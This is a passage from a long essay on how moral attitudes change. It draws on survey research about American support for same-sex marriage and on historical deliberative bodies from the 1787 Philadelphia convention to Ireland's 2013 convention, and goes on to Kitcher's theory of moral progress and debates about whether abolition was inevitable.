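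No survey can fully separate the effects of growing older from the method's two results, because a person's birth year and age add up to the survey year. If people become stricter with age, for example, *b* will understate how much changing times have made them more tolerant. Each survey also questions different people, so a cohort's average could rise a little because its least tolerant members died first, without anyone changing their mind.

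### How Americans changed

Baunach (2011), in *Decomposing Trends in Attitudes Toward Gay Marriage, 1988–2006*, attributed about two-thirds of the rise in support for same-sex marriage between 1988 and 2006 to people changing their minds and about a third to younger generations replacing older ones.

Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, went further back using the General Social Survey, a national survey. It did not ask about same-sex marriage until 1988, but it had asked since 1973 whether sex between two adults of the same sex was wrong. From 39,772 responses, they worked out what had changed the share who answered "not wrong at all". The figures are in percentage points.

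| Period | Total change | Intracohort change | Cohort replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | +3.5 | −4.6 | +4.8 |
| 1991–2002 | +16.9 | +9.6 | +4.9 |
| 2002–2018 | +26.6 | +21.0 | +8.2 |
| 1973–2018 | +47.0 | +27.2 | +17.4 |

The two parts do not add up exactly to the total, because opinion did not move in a straight line.

Until 1991 overall opinion barely changed because two trends cancelled each other out. Younger, more accepting cohorts were replacing older ones, while people already in the population were becoming less accepting. After 1991 people began changing their minds and becoming more accepting, and such changes of mind accounted for 79% of the total change from 2002 to 2018.

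Generational replacement never added much more than half a percentage point a year to acceptance. At that pace, the rise from 12% to 58% would have taken about 90 years, but it took 45. When Kranjac and Wagmiller adjusted for changes in the population's education, religious attendance, political views and other characteristics, their estimate of the replacement effect for the whole period shrank by 46%.

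Support for same-sex marriage grew far faster than opinion on most subjects changes. *Moving a Mountain* (Rosenfeld 2017) compared 483 attitudes that the General Social Survey had measured at least three times over at least ten years. The median attitude moved by 0.24 points a year, and 95% moved by less than 0.97. Support for same-sex marriage rose by 1.76 points a year, from 11.6% in 1988 to 59.2% in 2016, and no other attitude in the survey moved as far. A few attitudes on civil rights, measured by a different survey, changed faster in the 1960s, but for a shorter time.

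Between 1991 and 1993, the share of Americans who called gay sex "always wrong" fell suddenly from 77% to 66%. Rosenfeld found that generations whose average ages were then about 20, 40 and 60 all began to soften their views at about the same time, a pattern that the deaths of older people cannot produce.

Some evidence suggests that young people played a larger role. Pew Research Center's *Growing Support for Gay Marriage* (2013) reports that younger generations had become more accepting of homosexuality over the previous ten years, while older generations had changed little. Pew asked whether society should accept or discourage homosexuality, and a different question might have shown a different amount of change among older people.

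People who changed their minds did not all move in the same direction. Pacific Standard's *Gay Marriage* describes a survey in which people first interviewed in 2006 were interviewed again. Of those who had seemed to accept same-sex marriage the first time, 28% later favoured a more restrictive idea of marriage. Some of them may have answered carelessly one of the times, but a national average can hide a lot of movement in both directions.

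### Where the old view mostly dies out

Planck's idea fits many other attitudes better. *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends* (Hout 2022) compared how well birth cohort and survey year predicted people's answers on 283 attitudes, behaviours and identities in the General Social Survey. Cohort mattered more for 195 of them, while the two mattered equally for same-sex marriage. Hout let opinion follow any path over time, and thinks researchers should use methods that assume straight-line change, such as Firebaugh's, with caution, if at all.

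Attitudes to sex before marriage changed almost entirely because younger generations replaced older ones. In the early 1970s, 62% of Americans born before 1915 thought it was always wrong, while 51% of those born around 1954 thought it was not wrong at all. Neither group's views changed much afterwards.

Generational replacement also accounted for most of the change in views on whether men should be the breadwinners, a question closer to women's suffrage. Each cohort up to those born around 1966 rejected the idea more than the one before, but people born over the next thirty years held much the same views as one another. Replacement can keep changing opinion only while each new cohort differs from the last, and it would work more slowly if people lived much longer.

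Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement*, seem at first to contradict Baunach even on homosexuality. They fitted two models to each of 56 survey questions in eight countries. One predicted people's answers from their birth cohort alone, and the other also let each cohort's average change over time. For American views of homosexuality, the cohort-only model had about two-thirds of the other's explanatory power.

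But the cohort effect in this measure includes the gap between generations as well as change over time. Birth cohort helps predict how two people surveyed on the same day will differ, even if neither cohort is growing or dying out. Firebaugh's method is therefore the better guide to why the average rose.

Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey also asked 802 people which of the 56 questions their fellow citizens would find hard to discuss. Opinion on the harder subjects tended to change more through generational replacement, though the effect was small. This may be because people who avoid a subject seldom learn what others think about it, and so have little reason to reconsider.

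### Before opinion polls

Nobody can repeat this analysis for abolition or early women's suffrage. Repeated polling of the American public began only around 1935, seventy years after the Thirteenth Amendment and fifteen years after the suffrage amendment. Petitions rarely recorded ages, and their signers were not a random sample. Referendum results did not show how men of different ages had voted.

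The speed of a change can still rule out some explanations. Petition signatures against the British slave trade roughly quadrupled between 1788 and 1792, far too quickly for a new generation to explain the increase. But better organisation could explain much of it without many people changing their minds.

The share of Swiss men voting for women's suffrage rose by almost 33 points between the referendums of 1959 and 1971. Even if every man who died in those years had voted no and every new voter voted yes, replacement could explain the whole swing only if about a third of the voters in 1971 were new. Twelve years is closer to a quarter of an adult lifetime, so the share of new voters was probably nearer a quarter, and old and new voters cannot have split so completely. Unless very different men turned out to vote the second time, many must have changed their minds.

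Deaths may matter more when a few people can block a decision, as rich slave owners did in the Philadelphia Quakers' yearly meeting.

### Knowing someone gay

In 1985 about 23% of American adults told *Newsweek*'s pollsters that they had a gay or lesbian friend or acquaintance. By 2008 the figure was 67%. Rosenfeld attributes the rise to gay people coming out, which the AIDS epidemic had pushed many of them to do. Men whose partners were dying found they had no right to visit them in hospital or inherit from them, and could not organise to change this while staying hidden.

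The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1954 that contact between groups reduces prejudice if people meet as equals and the authorities support the contact. Contact may be unusually effective at reducing prejudice against gay people, because others often get to know them before learning that they are gay. For example, a parent who disapproves of homosexuality may learn that a child they have loved for twenty years is gay.

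Allport's conditions help explain why contact did so little to advance abolition and women's suffrage. Slaveholders saw enslaved people every day, and men lived with their wives and daughters, but the two sides did not meet as equals, and the law supported the inequality.

In *Newsweek*'s surveys, people with gay friends were more likely to support same-sex marriage, even after Rosenfeld controlled for age, party, region and other characteristics. He estimated that having a gay friend would raise a person's chance of supporting it from 35% to 53%. But gay people may have come out mainly to friends they expected to take it well, and this can't be ruled out when each person is interviewed only once. The timing also fits only loosely, since half of Americans had a gay friend by about 1995 but half did not support same-sex marriage until about 2012.

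Lee and Mutz (2018), in *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage*, had better evidence because they followed the same 1,378 American adults, who answered identical questions in November 2008, October 2014 and February 2016. They compared each person's answers with that person's earlier ones, so a liberal upbringing or a generous temperament could not create a false link. They also controlled for influences that affected everyone at once.

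People who gained a gay friend or relative, or learned that they already had one, became about 20 points more likely to support full marriage rights. People also became more supportive when they went to church less, stopped calling themselves born-again Christians or gained more education.

These effects were large for the people who experienced them, but few did. The share of people with gay friends or relatives rose only from 64% to 71%. Contact still explained more of the national change than any other factor Lee and Mutz measured, but all the factors together explained only about 4 points of a 13-point rise, and the rest came from something they did not measure.

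The study could not fully rule out that people changed their minds first and their gay friends then felt safe enough to tell them. A second model that allowed for this still showed an effect of contact. Both probably happened, with each person who came out making it a little easier for the next.

People's own accounts fit this. The Society Pages' *Same Sex, Different Attitudes* discusses a 2013 Pew survey in which about a third of those who had come to support same-sex marriage said they changed their minds because they knew someone gay. Politicians gave the same explanation. Rob Portman, a Republican senator from Ohio, reversed his position after his son came out, according to Michigan Public (2013). When President Barack Obama endorsed same-sex marriage in May 2012, he spoke of staff members who were raising children in same-sex relationships, in an interview quoted in Third Way's *The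 State of Relationship Recognition in 2012*. Politicians have reasons to prefer this explanation to saying they followed the polls, but they would be unlikely to give it if voters did not find it believable.

Contact with members of a group helps good causes to some extent, because people can check what they have heard about the group against someone they know. It doesn't help people whom others never meet or meet only as servants, or animals that people encounter only as food.

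### Cues from politicians

People tend to follow political leaders on subjects where they have no personal experience. Until 1992, nearly every prominent American politician who mentioned gay people did so with hostility. That year Bill Clinton promised to let gay people serve openly in the military, and when he accepted the Democratic nomination, he named them among the groups politicians had wrongly treated as outsiders.

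Rosenfeld thinks Clinton's words helped to change opinion, because opinion turned at just that time and in every generation. Clinton later signed both the Defense of Marriage Act and a law that required gay soldiers to hide their sexuality, so his words may have done more for gay people than his legislation. But the timing is only suggestive, because there was just one turning point and much else was happening around 1992, including a rise in the number of people coming out.

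Obama's endorsement allows a better test, because it fell between the first and second waves of the panel. If people were following him, Democrats and Black Americans should have moved further than others. Lee and Mutz found no sign of this, and Republicans moved more than Democrats, who had started out more supportive. They also found no extra movement among Catholics after Pope Francis took a gentler tone, or in states that had recently legalised same-sex marriage, although Flores and Barclay did find an effect of legalisation in the states they studied. By 2012 most Americans knew someone gay, so politicians' views may have had less influence on them.

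Money does not explain the change either. In the early 1990s the main national organisations opposed to gay rights had more than ten times the revenue of the main gay-rights groups, and in 2010 they still had about three times as much.

### Conversations on the doorstep

Surveys leave open whether a conversation changes someone's views, but an experiment can settle this because the researcher decides at random who has the conversation. In December 2014, *Science* published such an experiment by Michael LaCour, a graduate student, and the political scientist Donald Green. It appeared to show that a short talk with a canvasser could change people's minds about same-sex marriage.

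Three other researchers tried to reproduce it and failed. Broockman, Kalla and Aronow (2015), in *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)*, then showed that the data could hardly have come from the survey LaCour described. The first round of answers was statistically indistinguishable from those in an existing national survey, and the later changes looked like perfectly regular random noise. Green asked the journal to withdraw the article and said that LaCour had confessed to falsifying the data, according to PBS's *Science magazine pulls study gay equality canvassing*. Retraction Watch's *Science retracts troubled gay canvassing study against LaCour's objections* (2015) reports that *Science* retracted the article in May 2015 without LaCour's agreement.

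David Broockman and Joshua Kalla later ran a real experiment on attitudes to transgender people, reported in *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016). Canvassers in South Florida talked with some voters for about ten minutes and encouraged them to see things from a transgender person's point of view, for instance by recalling a time when others had judged them for being different. The canvassers talked with a comparison group about recycling.

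The conversations reduced prejudice against transgender people, and the effect lasted at least three months. It was about 0.2 standard deviations, roughly enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 58th. Science Codex's *Brief face-to-face talk can shift anti-transgender attitudes* notes that this was larger than the change in Americans' attitudes to gay and lesbian people between 1998 and 2012, and that transgender and non-transgender canvassers were equally effective. When Kalla and Broockman repeated the approach in four states, the effect was about half as large.

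The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Gay persuasion update* (2016), expected such conversations to work less well in a real campaign, where both sides try to persuade. Voters in the Florida experiment remained more supportive of a law against discrimination after hearing arguments against it, which partly addresses this concern, but a researcher's counterargument is milder than months of hostile advertising. Gelman also quotes Paluck's estimate that only about 11% of the hundreds of recent studies on reducing prejudice tested the effects of real-world interventions.

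Canvassers reached only a tiny share of Americans, so they cannot have produced the national change. But the experiment shows that one conversation can lastingly change adults' minds on a subject like this, and gay people and their families had been having similar conversations for decades. The method isn't limited to good causes. A canvasser could also ask voters to imagine being a clerk who could lose her job because her religion forbids her to issue a marriage licence to a same-sex couple.

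### The decline since 2022

Support for same-sex marriage stopped rising in the early 2020s and then fell. Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports support of 71% in 2022 and 2023, 69% in 2024 and 65% in May 2026. The share who called gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable fell from 71% in 2022 to 62%, the lowest since 2016.

Most of the decline was among Republicans, whose support for same-sex marriage fell from 55% in 2021 and 2022 to 37% in 2026. Support fell by six points to 67% among independents and stayed at 87% among Democrats. These figures do not show how many Republicans changed their minds, because people also join and leave parties. Some who supported same-sex marriage in 2022 may since have stopped calling themselves Republicans.

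Gallup points out that the decline came as conservative leaders were attacking programmes meant to promote acceptance of gay people and other groups. If cues from politicians helped raise support in the 1990s, they could also be lowering it now. Nobody has yet tested this with a panel like Lee and Mutz's.

Support for same-sex marriage fell six points between 2022 and 2026. Generational turnover cannot explain the fall unless the newest adults are less supportive than the people they replace. Before 2018, turnover raised acceptance of gay sex by about half a point a year. If it was still having the same effect on support for same-sex marriage, it should have added about two points between 2022 and 2026, so support among people who were already adults must have fallen by about eight points.

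*Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* (Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson, 2022) argues that opinion should mostly move in one direction over time, towards whichever position people can justify better with generally accepted kinds of argument. This would favour good causes, at least where people accept good kinds of argument. Supporters of same-sex marriage can appeal to fairness and to the lack of harm to anyone else, so on this theory their view should keep gaining support. The theory would not lead one to expect a four-year decline, though such a decline does not refute a theory about long-run trends.

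Other attitudes have moved back and forth for decades. American views on abortion differ little between generations, according to *Does support for the legal right to an abortion differ across generations*. These views became more conservative in the 1980s, more liberal in the 1990s and more conservative again in the early 2000s, and have drifted in a liberal direction since. People of all ages also became more hostile to homosexuality between 1973 and 1991.

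Generational replacement is slower than people changing their minds and harder to reverse, but it can also move opinion in a bad direction. *Public Support for Democracy in the United States Has Declined Generationally* reports that each cohort of Americans born after the 1940s supported democracy less than the one before, even after accounting for age. If that pattern lasts, the same process that strengthened support for same-sex marriage will weaken support for democracy as older people die.

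Support for same-sex marriage rose so quickly mainly because people changed their minds, not because older generations died. This is less reassuring in one respect, because people who have changed their minds once can do so again. Support has fallen since 2022, though in 2026 it was still higher than the 61% of 2016, the year after *Obergefell*. Younger adults are still more supportive than older ones, which should help to raise support, but this was also true in 2022 and did not prevent the fall.

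## What convened deliberation did where it took place

Most Americans who changed their minds about same-sex marriage did so over years, in unplanned conversations. Ireland also had a planned one in April 2013, when a group of citizens and politicians spent a weekend hearing evidence on same-sex marriage and then voted to recommend it.

Broadly, no convened deliberation produced any of the three reforms, as the argument from undirected change assumes. But several convened bodies did debate part of the question, with very different results.

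| Body | Members | Task | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Convention, Philadelphia, 1787 | 55 men from 12 states | Revise the agreement that joined the states | A new constitution that protected slavery |
| Virginia House of Delegates, Richmond, 1832 | 134 white men | Respond to Nat Turner's revolt | No emancipation |
| World Anti-Slavery Convention, London, 1840 | More than 400 men | Promote abolition worldwide | Women could watch but not take part |
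| Speaker's Conference, London, 1916–17 | 32 MPs and peers, all men, and the Speaker | Propose changes to electoral law | Votes for some women |
| Constitutional Convention, Ireland, 2012–14 | 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair | Recommend changes to the constitution | Support for same-sex marriage |

Two of the five cases fit the definition only loosely. The states sent delegates to Philadelphia to repair the national government, not to judge slavery, and Virginia's House of Delegates was an ordinary legislature.

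### Slavery as something to trade

The Philadelphia delegates met behind closed doors for four months. About 25 of them owned slaves. Several attacked slavery anyway, including George Mason of Virginia, who owned more than a hundred people. John Rutledge of South Carolina answered that "religion and humanity had nothing to do with this question". He said the question was whether the southern states would join the Union.

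The delegates then made a deal. South Carolina and Georgia wanted to go on importing slaves, and New England wanted Congress to be able to pass shipping laws by a simple majority. A committee proposed to allow the simple majority and to stop Congress from banning slave imports before 1800. A South Carolinian moved to change the date to 1808, and the motion passed seven states to four. All three New England states present voted for it, and Virginia voted against it.

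The convention also counted three-fifths of the slaves in each state when it allotted seats in the House of Representatives, and it required free states to return people who had escaped slavery. The Pennsylvania Abolition Society had written an appeal to the convention against the slave trade. Benjamin Franklin, the society's president and a delegate, never presented it.

The three-fifths rule gave slaveholding states extra seats in Congress and extra votes for president until the Civil War. South Carolina reopened its slave imports in 1803 and brought in about 40,000 Africans before the national ban took effect on 1 January 1808, the first day the Constitution allowed. In the delegates' defence, the previous national government had no power to ban the trade, and they believed that South Carolina and Georgia would otherwise stay out of the Union. But slavery was one item among many, so delegates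 who disliked it could give way on it to get something they wanted more.

### Two weeks of debate in Virginia

Virginia's legislators debated slavery as a question in its own right. After Nat Turner's revolt, Quakers and others petitioned for emancipation, and in January 1832 the House of Delegates debated it for two weeks while newspapers printed the speeches. The enslaved, nearly two in five Virginians, had no say. The state constitution also gave the eastern counties, where most slaveholders lived, more seats than their share of the white population would have given them.

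Thomas Jefferson Randolph, a grandson of the former president, put forward the main plan, under which children born to enslaved mothers from 4 July 1840 would become the property of the state when they grew up. The state would hire them out until they had earned the cost of sending them out of the country. The plan would have freed nobody already alive, and slaveholders could have avoided it by selling people to other states in time. Even so, the House rejected a motion declaring that it was expedient to act, by 73 votes to 58.

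The debate may even have helped slavery. Thomas Dew, a professor at the College of William and Mary, published a long review of it that same year. He calculated that slaves made up nearly a third of the state's wealth, argued that Virginia could not afford to buy them or ship them away, and defended slavery itself. Southerners drew on his arguments for decades.

### The women behind the bar

The British and Foreign Anti-Slavery Society called the World Anti-Slavery Convention, which opened in London on 12 June 1840. American societies had sent several women as delegates, among them the Quaker preacher Lucretia Mott. The men spent most of the first day debating whether to admit them. Opponents said that the invitation was meant for gentlemen and that seating women would offend British custom, and some clergymen cited scripture. A large majority voted to exclude the women, who had to listen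 from behind a bar at the end of the hall. The convention had no legal power. It passed resolutions, such as one urging churches to expel slaveholders.

Elizabeth Cady Stanton, who was there because her husband was a delegate, met Mott for the first time. In 1848 the two helped organise the meeting at Seneca Falls, New York. About 300 people attended, and the meeting demanded the vote for women. In a history of the movement published in 1881, Stanton and her co-editors wrote that she and Mott had decided in London to hold such a meeting.

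The link between the 1840 London convention and the Seneca Falls meeting eight years later is weaker than it sounds. In an 1855 letter to Stanton, Mott remembered the idea of a women's convention coming up in Boston in 1841. A group of mostly Quaker women planned Seneca Falls over tea a few days beforehand. American abolitionists had already split over women's role a month before the London convention opened, and New York passed a law on married women's property in the spring of 1848. The historian Lisa Tetrault argues in *The Myth of Seneca Falls* (2014) that Stanton and Susan B. Anthony made the 1848 meeting into the movement's origin only after the Civil War, partly to strengthen their own claim to lead it. Stanton met Mott in London and left with a lasting grievance, but American women would very probably have organised without the convention.

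### A compromise on women's votes

The Speaker's Conference had no women members either. It met in private from October 1916, and its chairman, James Lowther, the Speaker of the Commons, opposed women's suffrage. He left the subject until the members had agreed on most other things. They then voted by 15 to 6 to give some women the vote, and by 12 to 10 against equal terms with men. They suggested a minimum age of 30 or 35 and the property qualification that Parliament later adopted.

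Parliament chose 30 as the minimum voting age for women. Millicent Fawcett, who led the largest law-abiding suffrage society, accepted the limit because she feared losing the whole bill. The parties had their own calculations, but the conference gave them a package that each could support without having proposed it. Under the compromise, younger women had to wait another ten years for the vote.

### Ireland's weekend on marriage

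Ireland's Constitutional Convention also began with politicians avoiding a quarrel. After the 2011 election, the Labour Party wanted a referendum on same-sex marriage, but Fine Gael, its larger coalition partner, had no agreed position. *Strategic Motivations and Normative Objectives* (Saintraint and Suiter, 2024) describes how the two parties settled on a convention, whose mixed membership was a compromise between their plans for political reform. *The Path to Marriage Equality In Ireland* (Parker, 2017) quotes the columnist Noel Whelan, a supporter of same-sex marriage, who called the idea a "sham" that would set aside awkward issues.

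The citizens were chosen at random. Twenty-nine of the politicians came from the Irish parliament and four from Northern Ireland's assembly. The convention received 1,077 submissions on same-sex marriage, according to the Oireachtas' *Third Report of the Constitutional Convention* (2013), the record of the parliamentary debate that followed. Over the weekend of 13 and 14 April 2013, members heard from lawyers and child psychologists, questioned them, and talked in small groups. Each side had equal time. The speakers included a Catholic bishop and a gay man who opposed same-sex marriage.

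Two young adults with lesbian mothers also spoke. One, Conor Prendergast, who was engaged to a woman, said that his parents had been together for 32 years and deserved the recognition he was about to receive. Parker reports that, by many accounts, this was the turning point. The opponents who followed made mostly legal arguments.

The convention then voted by 79% to 19% to recommend same-sex marriage. According to a note by the convention's successor, Ireland's Citizens' Assembly (2017), the organisers announced results only as percentages and later destroyed the ballots. The official result therefore does not show whether the citizens and the politicians voted differently. On 22 May 2015 voters approved same-sex marriage by 1,201,607 to 734,300, or 62% to 38%, on a turnout of 60.5%, according to Referendum.ie's *Referendum on the Thirty-fourth Amendment of the Constitution (Marriage Equality)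 Bill 2015*.

### Did the convention influence the referendum?

The convention probably helped to bring the referendum about. The coalition's programme had not promised one, and the prime minister, Enda Kenny, was a cautious social conservative who could easily have put it off. *Understanding the 2015 Marriage Referendum in Ireland* (Elkink, Farrell and colleagues, 2015) argues that the size of the convention's vote and the press coverage pushed him into supporting a referendum. Because every party had members at the convention, none tried to exploit the issue afterwards. Campaigners also learned from the convention which arguments worked on ordinary people.

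The evidence that the convention changed votes is thinner. In the week after the referendum, Elkink and colleagues surveyed 1,006 adults and tested their knowledge of the convention with four true-or-false statements. People who knew more about it were more likely to have voted yes, after controlling for age, class, social attitudes and knowledge of the referendum. They were no more likely to have voted at all. But people who already favoured same-sex marriage may have followed the convention more closely. The survey also overstated support, since 71% of those who said they had voted claimed to have voted yes. David Farrell, one of the researchers, had led the pilot project on which the government modelled the convention.

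Irish opinion had already moved a long way by 2013. Polls had shown clear majorities for same-sex marriage before the convention met. The Blog of the International Journal of Constitutional Law called the convention's vote "not unexpected" and same-sex marriage in Ireland "seemingly inevitable".

In a second referendum held on the same day, voters rejected another of the convention's recommendations, a lower minimum age for presidential candidates, by about three to one. The convention's endorsement was not enough to carry a proposal that hardly anyone had been asking for. Doyle and Walsh (2020), in *Deliberation in Constitutional Amendment*, followed up all 28 constitutional changes that the convention and the first Citizens' Assembly recommended between 2012 and 2018. Only three became law, on same-sex marriage, blasphemy and abortion. In each case people had already been pressing for change,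 and the government was willing. The government rejected a proposal to let citizens propose laws, even though 83% of the convention backed it, a larger share than backed same-sex marriage.

The assembly on abortion may have done more. Doyle and Walsh point out that large majorities opposed abortion on request when the assembly began work. Eighteen months later, 66% of voters approved an amendment knowing that the government intended to allow abortion on request in early pregnancy. Doyle and Walsh think the assembly helped decide how far the reform went, though they do not think it created the demand for reform.

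Suiter and Reidy (2020) found in *Does deliberation help deliver informed electorates* that Irish voters' choices matched their own values more closely in referendums that followed a deliberative phase. That is a benefit, but it would also help voters with bad values act on them.

### Why some bodies helped and others did harm

None of the first four bodies admitted the people whose rights were at issue. The Speaker's Conference shows that such a body can still do some good, but its members would probably have found it harder to make women wait until 30 to vote if some of them had been women. In Ireland, gay campaigners presented their own case, and members could question them.

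The members' personal stakes also differed greatly. Many of the men in Philadelphia and Richmond would have been voting away their own property, while a randomly chosen Irish citizen had nothing comparable to lose.

Prior opinion mattered at least as much. By 1916 most MPs could accept women's suffrage in some form, and by 2013 most Irish people favoured same-sex marriage. Both bodies turned an already common view into terms politicians could adopt. In Virginia, where the slaveholding counties were firmly opposed, two weeks of open debate after a frightening slave revolt did not produce even a plan to free children born in the future.

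The more power a convened body had, the harder its mistakes were to correct. The Philadelphia delegates wrote into the Constitution a ban on amending the clause on slave imports before 1808. The London convention humiliated the women delegates but could not take any right away from them. The Speaker's Conference and the Irish convention could only make recommendations, which left Parliament and the voters free to refuse. The drawback of a purely advisory body is that governments can also ignore its good advice. Some of the politicians Saintraint and Suiter interviewed complained that colleagues used citizens' assemblies for "kicking the can down the road".

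These differences tended to occur together, and five cases are too few to tell which mattered most. The Irish convention was inclusive, had little at stake, followed public opinion and lacked final power, so its success does not show what an equally inclusive body would have done in Virginia.

### Kitcher's ideal conversation

In *Moral Progress* (2021), the philosopher Philip Kitcher draws on the abolition of slavery, the expansion of opportunities for women and the acceptance of same-sex love to argue that societies should deliberate on purpose. *The Munich Lectures in Ethics 2019*, the Center for Ethics and Philosophy in Practice's outline of the lectures that became the book, describes his view that such progress was typically blind, depended on happy accidents and could easily have gone the other way. In *A method for moral progress* (2022), Kitcher says he wants to make moral progress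 "less chancy and less bloody".

He does not think of moral progress as the discovery of truths that were there all along. On his account, early humans invented morality because they were not responsive enough to one another's needs to live together easily, and it improves when it makes people more responsive. Progress means getting away from a problem, and nobody has to know the final destination. His method, which he calls *democratic contractualism*, runs roughly as follows:

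1. Someone resents a situation that accepted morality permits. That is enough to make it a candidate for inquiry.
2. Representatives of different points of view, well informed and sympathetic to the people complaining, decide which complaints are urgent.
3. Each urgent complaint goes to a conversation that includes the perspective of everyone affected. The participants use the best information available and try to enter into one another's feelings.
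4. A change is justified if an ideal conversation of this kind would endorse it.
5. A justified change counts as progress if people would keep it through every later round of such conversations, however long they went on.

Some people accept an unjust arrangement because they grew up with it, as many women once did. Kitcher calls this *false consciousness*. He argues that to deal with it, societies should regularly review the roles they close off to particular groups, even when nobody complains.

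Real conversations can only approximate the ideal, but Kitcher wants people to try. In an interview reported in Justice Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress*, he called France's Citizens' Convention on Climate, another randomly chosen body, a good start and said other countries should hold their own. His proposal is much more modest than the long reflection, because societies would take up problems one at a time without having to put anything else on hold.

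Philadelphia and Richmond were failures of inclusion by Kitcher's standard, so they do not refute him. He might even cite them as evidence of what goes wrong without his method. But they cast doubt on how he derives the method from history. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress*, a 2023 article in the philosophy journal *Inquiry*, quotes his advice to "compress the history, collapse the stereotypes, focus only on the heroes" and points out that this approach assumes the great reforms all followed roughly one procedure, which is a historical claim that could be false. The history looks much less like a conversation when revolts, party bargains and court orders are left in.

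### Conflict or conversation?

Kitcher's book includes replies from three philosophers, Amia Srinivasan, Susan Neiman and Rahel Jaeggi. One of them, quoted in *Philip Kitcher, "Moral Progress"* (Kellogg, 2022), writes that much moral progress has been "a history of power", in which the oppressed eventually seized some power from their rulers.

This describes Saint-Domingue well, and much of the American Civil War. It fits same-sex marriage in the United States less well, since tens of millions of people changed their minds and gay people had little power to force them to. Kitcher also answers that he is describing how people could make progress, not how they usually have. He regards the failure to invite the suffragists to a conversation as a mistake that societies can avoid in the future.

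The objection is stronger if it also concerns the future. People who benefit from an injustice have little reason to join an inclusive conversation, or to accept its result, until someone makes it against their interests to refuse. Virginia's slaveholders debated emancipation only because of a revolt, and then voted it down. Even in Ireland, the convention followed years of lobbying and a lawsuit, and Labour secured it in coalition negotiations. Some kind of conflict had put each of these questions on the agenda. This is close to Anderson's view of contention, except that the Irish case suggests a well-run conversation can then speed up change.

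Kellogg finds both models too simple. He argues that preferences rest on habits, which talk alone seldom changes. A long conflict, he says, can change those habits and even what the two sides think they are arguing about. His example is assisted dying in the United States. The trial of Jack Kevorkian, a doctor who helped patients die, began as a dispute over whether such a death was suicide or homicide, and the debate later widened to under what conditions the law should allow it.

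Motivation is another problem. Testini (2024), in *Kitcher, Philip, Moral Progress*, notes that people often know what is right and still do not do it, and that Kitcher does not explain how a conversation would help. Britain was in this position in the 1780s, when many people already thought slavery wrong. Testini also suspects that the method tacitly assumes a moral truth of the kind Kitcher wants to do without, that everyone has an equal right to take part.

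It is also unclear who should take part in the conversation. Lalumera (2025), in *The Experts, the Virtuous and the Wounded*, sees a tension between including everyone and requiring participants to be virtuous. Abolition affected slaveholders, so Kitcher's method has to represent them. If they had taken part with their views unchanged, they would have refused to endorse abolition. But admitting only those who sympathised with enslaved people would have settled most of the question before the conversation began.

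The review of closed-off roles raises another difficulty. If a change counts as progress only because the right procedure would approve it, then nothing is wrong until somebody complains. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* argues that, without a standard outside the procedure, Kitcher has no grounds for requiring a search for wrongs that nobody has noticed. The difficulty arises only where no one objects. Even in Appenzell Innerrhoden, where most women polled opposed having the vote, enough of them wanted it for an inquiry to begin.

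Kitcher has a rule for people whom others refuse to hear. If someone claims that a group's complaints don't deserve sympathy because of the kind of people its members are, an inquiry must examine that claim. The rule therefore depends on someone holding the inquiry. Gay people in Ireland could vote, sue and stand for parliament, so they could press for a hearing and object if it was unfair. Enslaved Virginians could do none of this, and the only body with the authority to give them a hearing was the legislature that had just voted against freeing their future children.

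## Whether the changes would have come anyway

Slavery in Virginia ended 33 years after the legislators in Richmond voted to leave it alone. In hindsight, their vote can look like a short delay in something that was bound to happen. If abolition was inevitable, that would support the argument from undirected change, because a process deserves trust only if it usually succeeds, but the argument relies on luck if abolition could easily have failed.

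### A quarrel about blame

Brown thinks British abolitionism might never have begun without the American Revolution. Before it, he says, there was a kind of conspiracy of silence about slavery in the British Empire, since slavery benefited everyone except the enslaved. The dispute over taxing the American colonies broke that silence. Appealing to British rights did not help the colonists, because Parliament was sovereign under the British constitution, so they began to claim natural rights instead. Critics in Britain replied that slaveholders could hardly believe in natural rights, and the colonists answered that British ships had brought the slaves.

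Each side was now describing slavery as somebody's fault, though neither was proposing to free anyone. Blaming someone implied that people had chosen slavery and could choose otherwise. If owning slaves showed bad character, people could show their virtue by opposing slavery, which made opposition a source of moral capital. After Britain lost the war, its elite spent a few years asking what had gone wrong with the empire, and some of them began to question the slave trade.

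Brown doubts that London could have acted against slavery if the American colonies had stayed in the empire. Americans had reacted furiously to the Tea Act even though it lowered the duty on tea, so they would hardly have let Parliament tell them how to treat their slaves. The planters of Virginia and Jamaica could also have lobbied together. The slave trade was not in decline when the campaign against it began.

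The campaign was also lucky later. The government that banned the trade in 1807 had taken office the year before, after William Pitt's death, for reasons unrelated to slavery. It included several long-standing supporters of abolition and lasted only about a year. But campaigners had by then been pressing Parliament for almost twenty years and were ready to use such an opportunity. Brown told 80,000 Hours that the most unlikely step was the start of a movement. He thinks a law against the slave trade or slavery became far more likely once a movement existed and each generation took it up.

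Brown believes that without British pressure, slavery could have lasted "well into the 20th century". In some places it did, despite that pressure. Saudi Arabia abolished slavery in 1962, and Mauritania announced its abolition in 1980.

Brown makes the claim more strongly in some places than in others. He told 80,000 Hours that the nineteenth century's changes were "very unlikely" given the world of the eighteenth, but in *Making Sense of Moral Change* he says only that today's consensus against slavery was not inevitable. He also warns that nobody can know how events would have gone otherwise. He thinks that if Clarkson had died of smallpox at the age of six, Britain might still have had an antislavery movement, but a different one.

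### MacAskill's even odds

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill draws on Brown to argue that people can change a society's values for a very long time. In his account, a change is more contingent the longer the world would have gone without it if its supporters had failed. He told 80,000 Hours that one might give a world with today's technology a 50% chance, or even lower, of having banned slavery.

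His evidence includes the Netherlands, where he thinks the Industrial Revolution could easily have started, but where petitions against slavery got almost no signatures. He also points out that industrial states have gone back to forced labour. Nazi Germany used about 11 million forced labourers, who at the peak made up around a quarter of its workforce.

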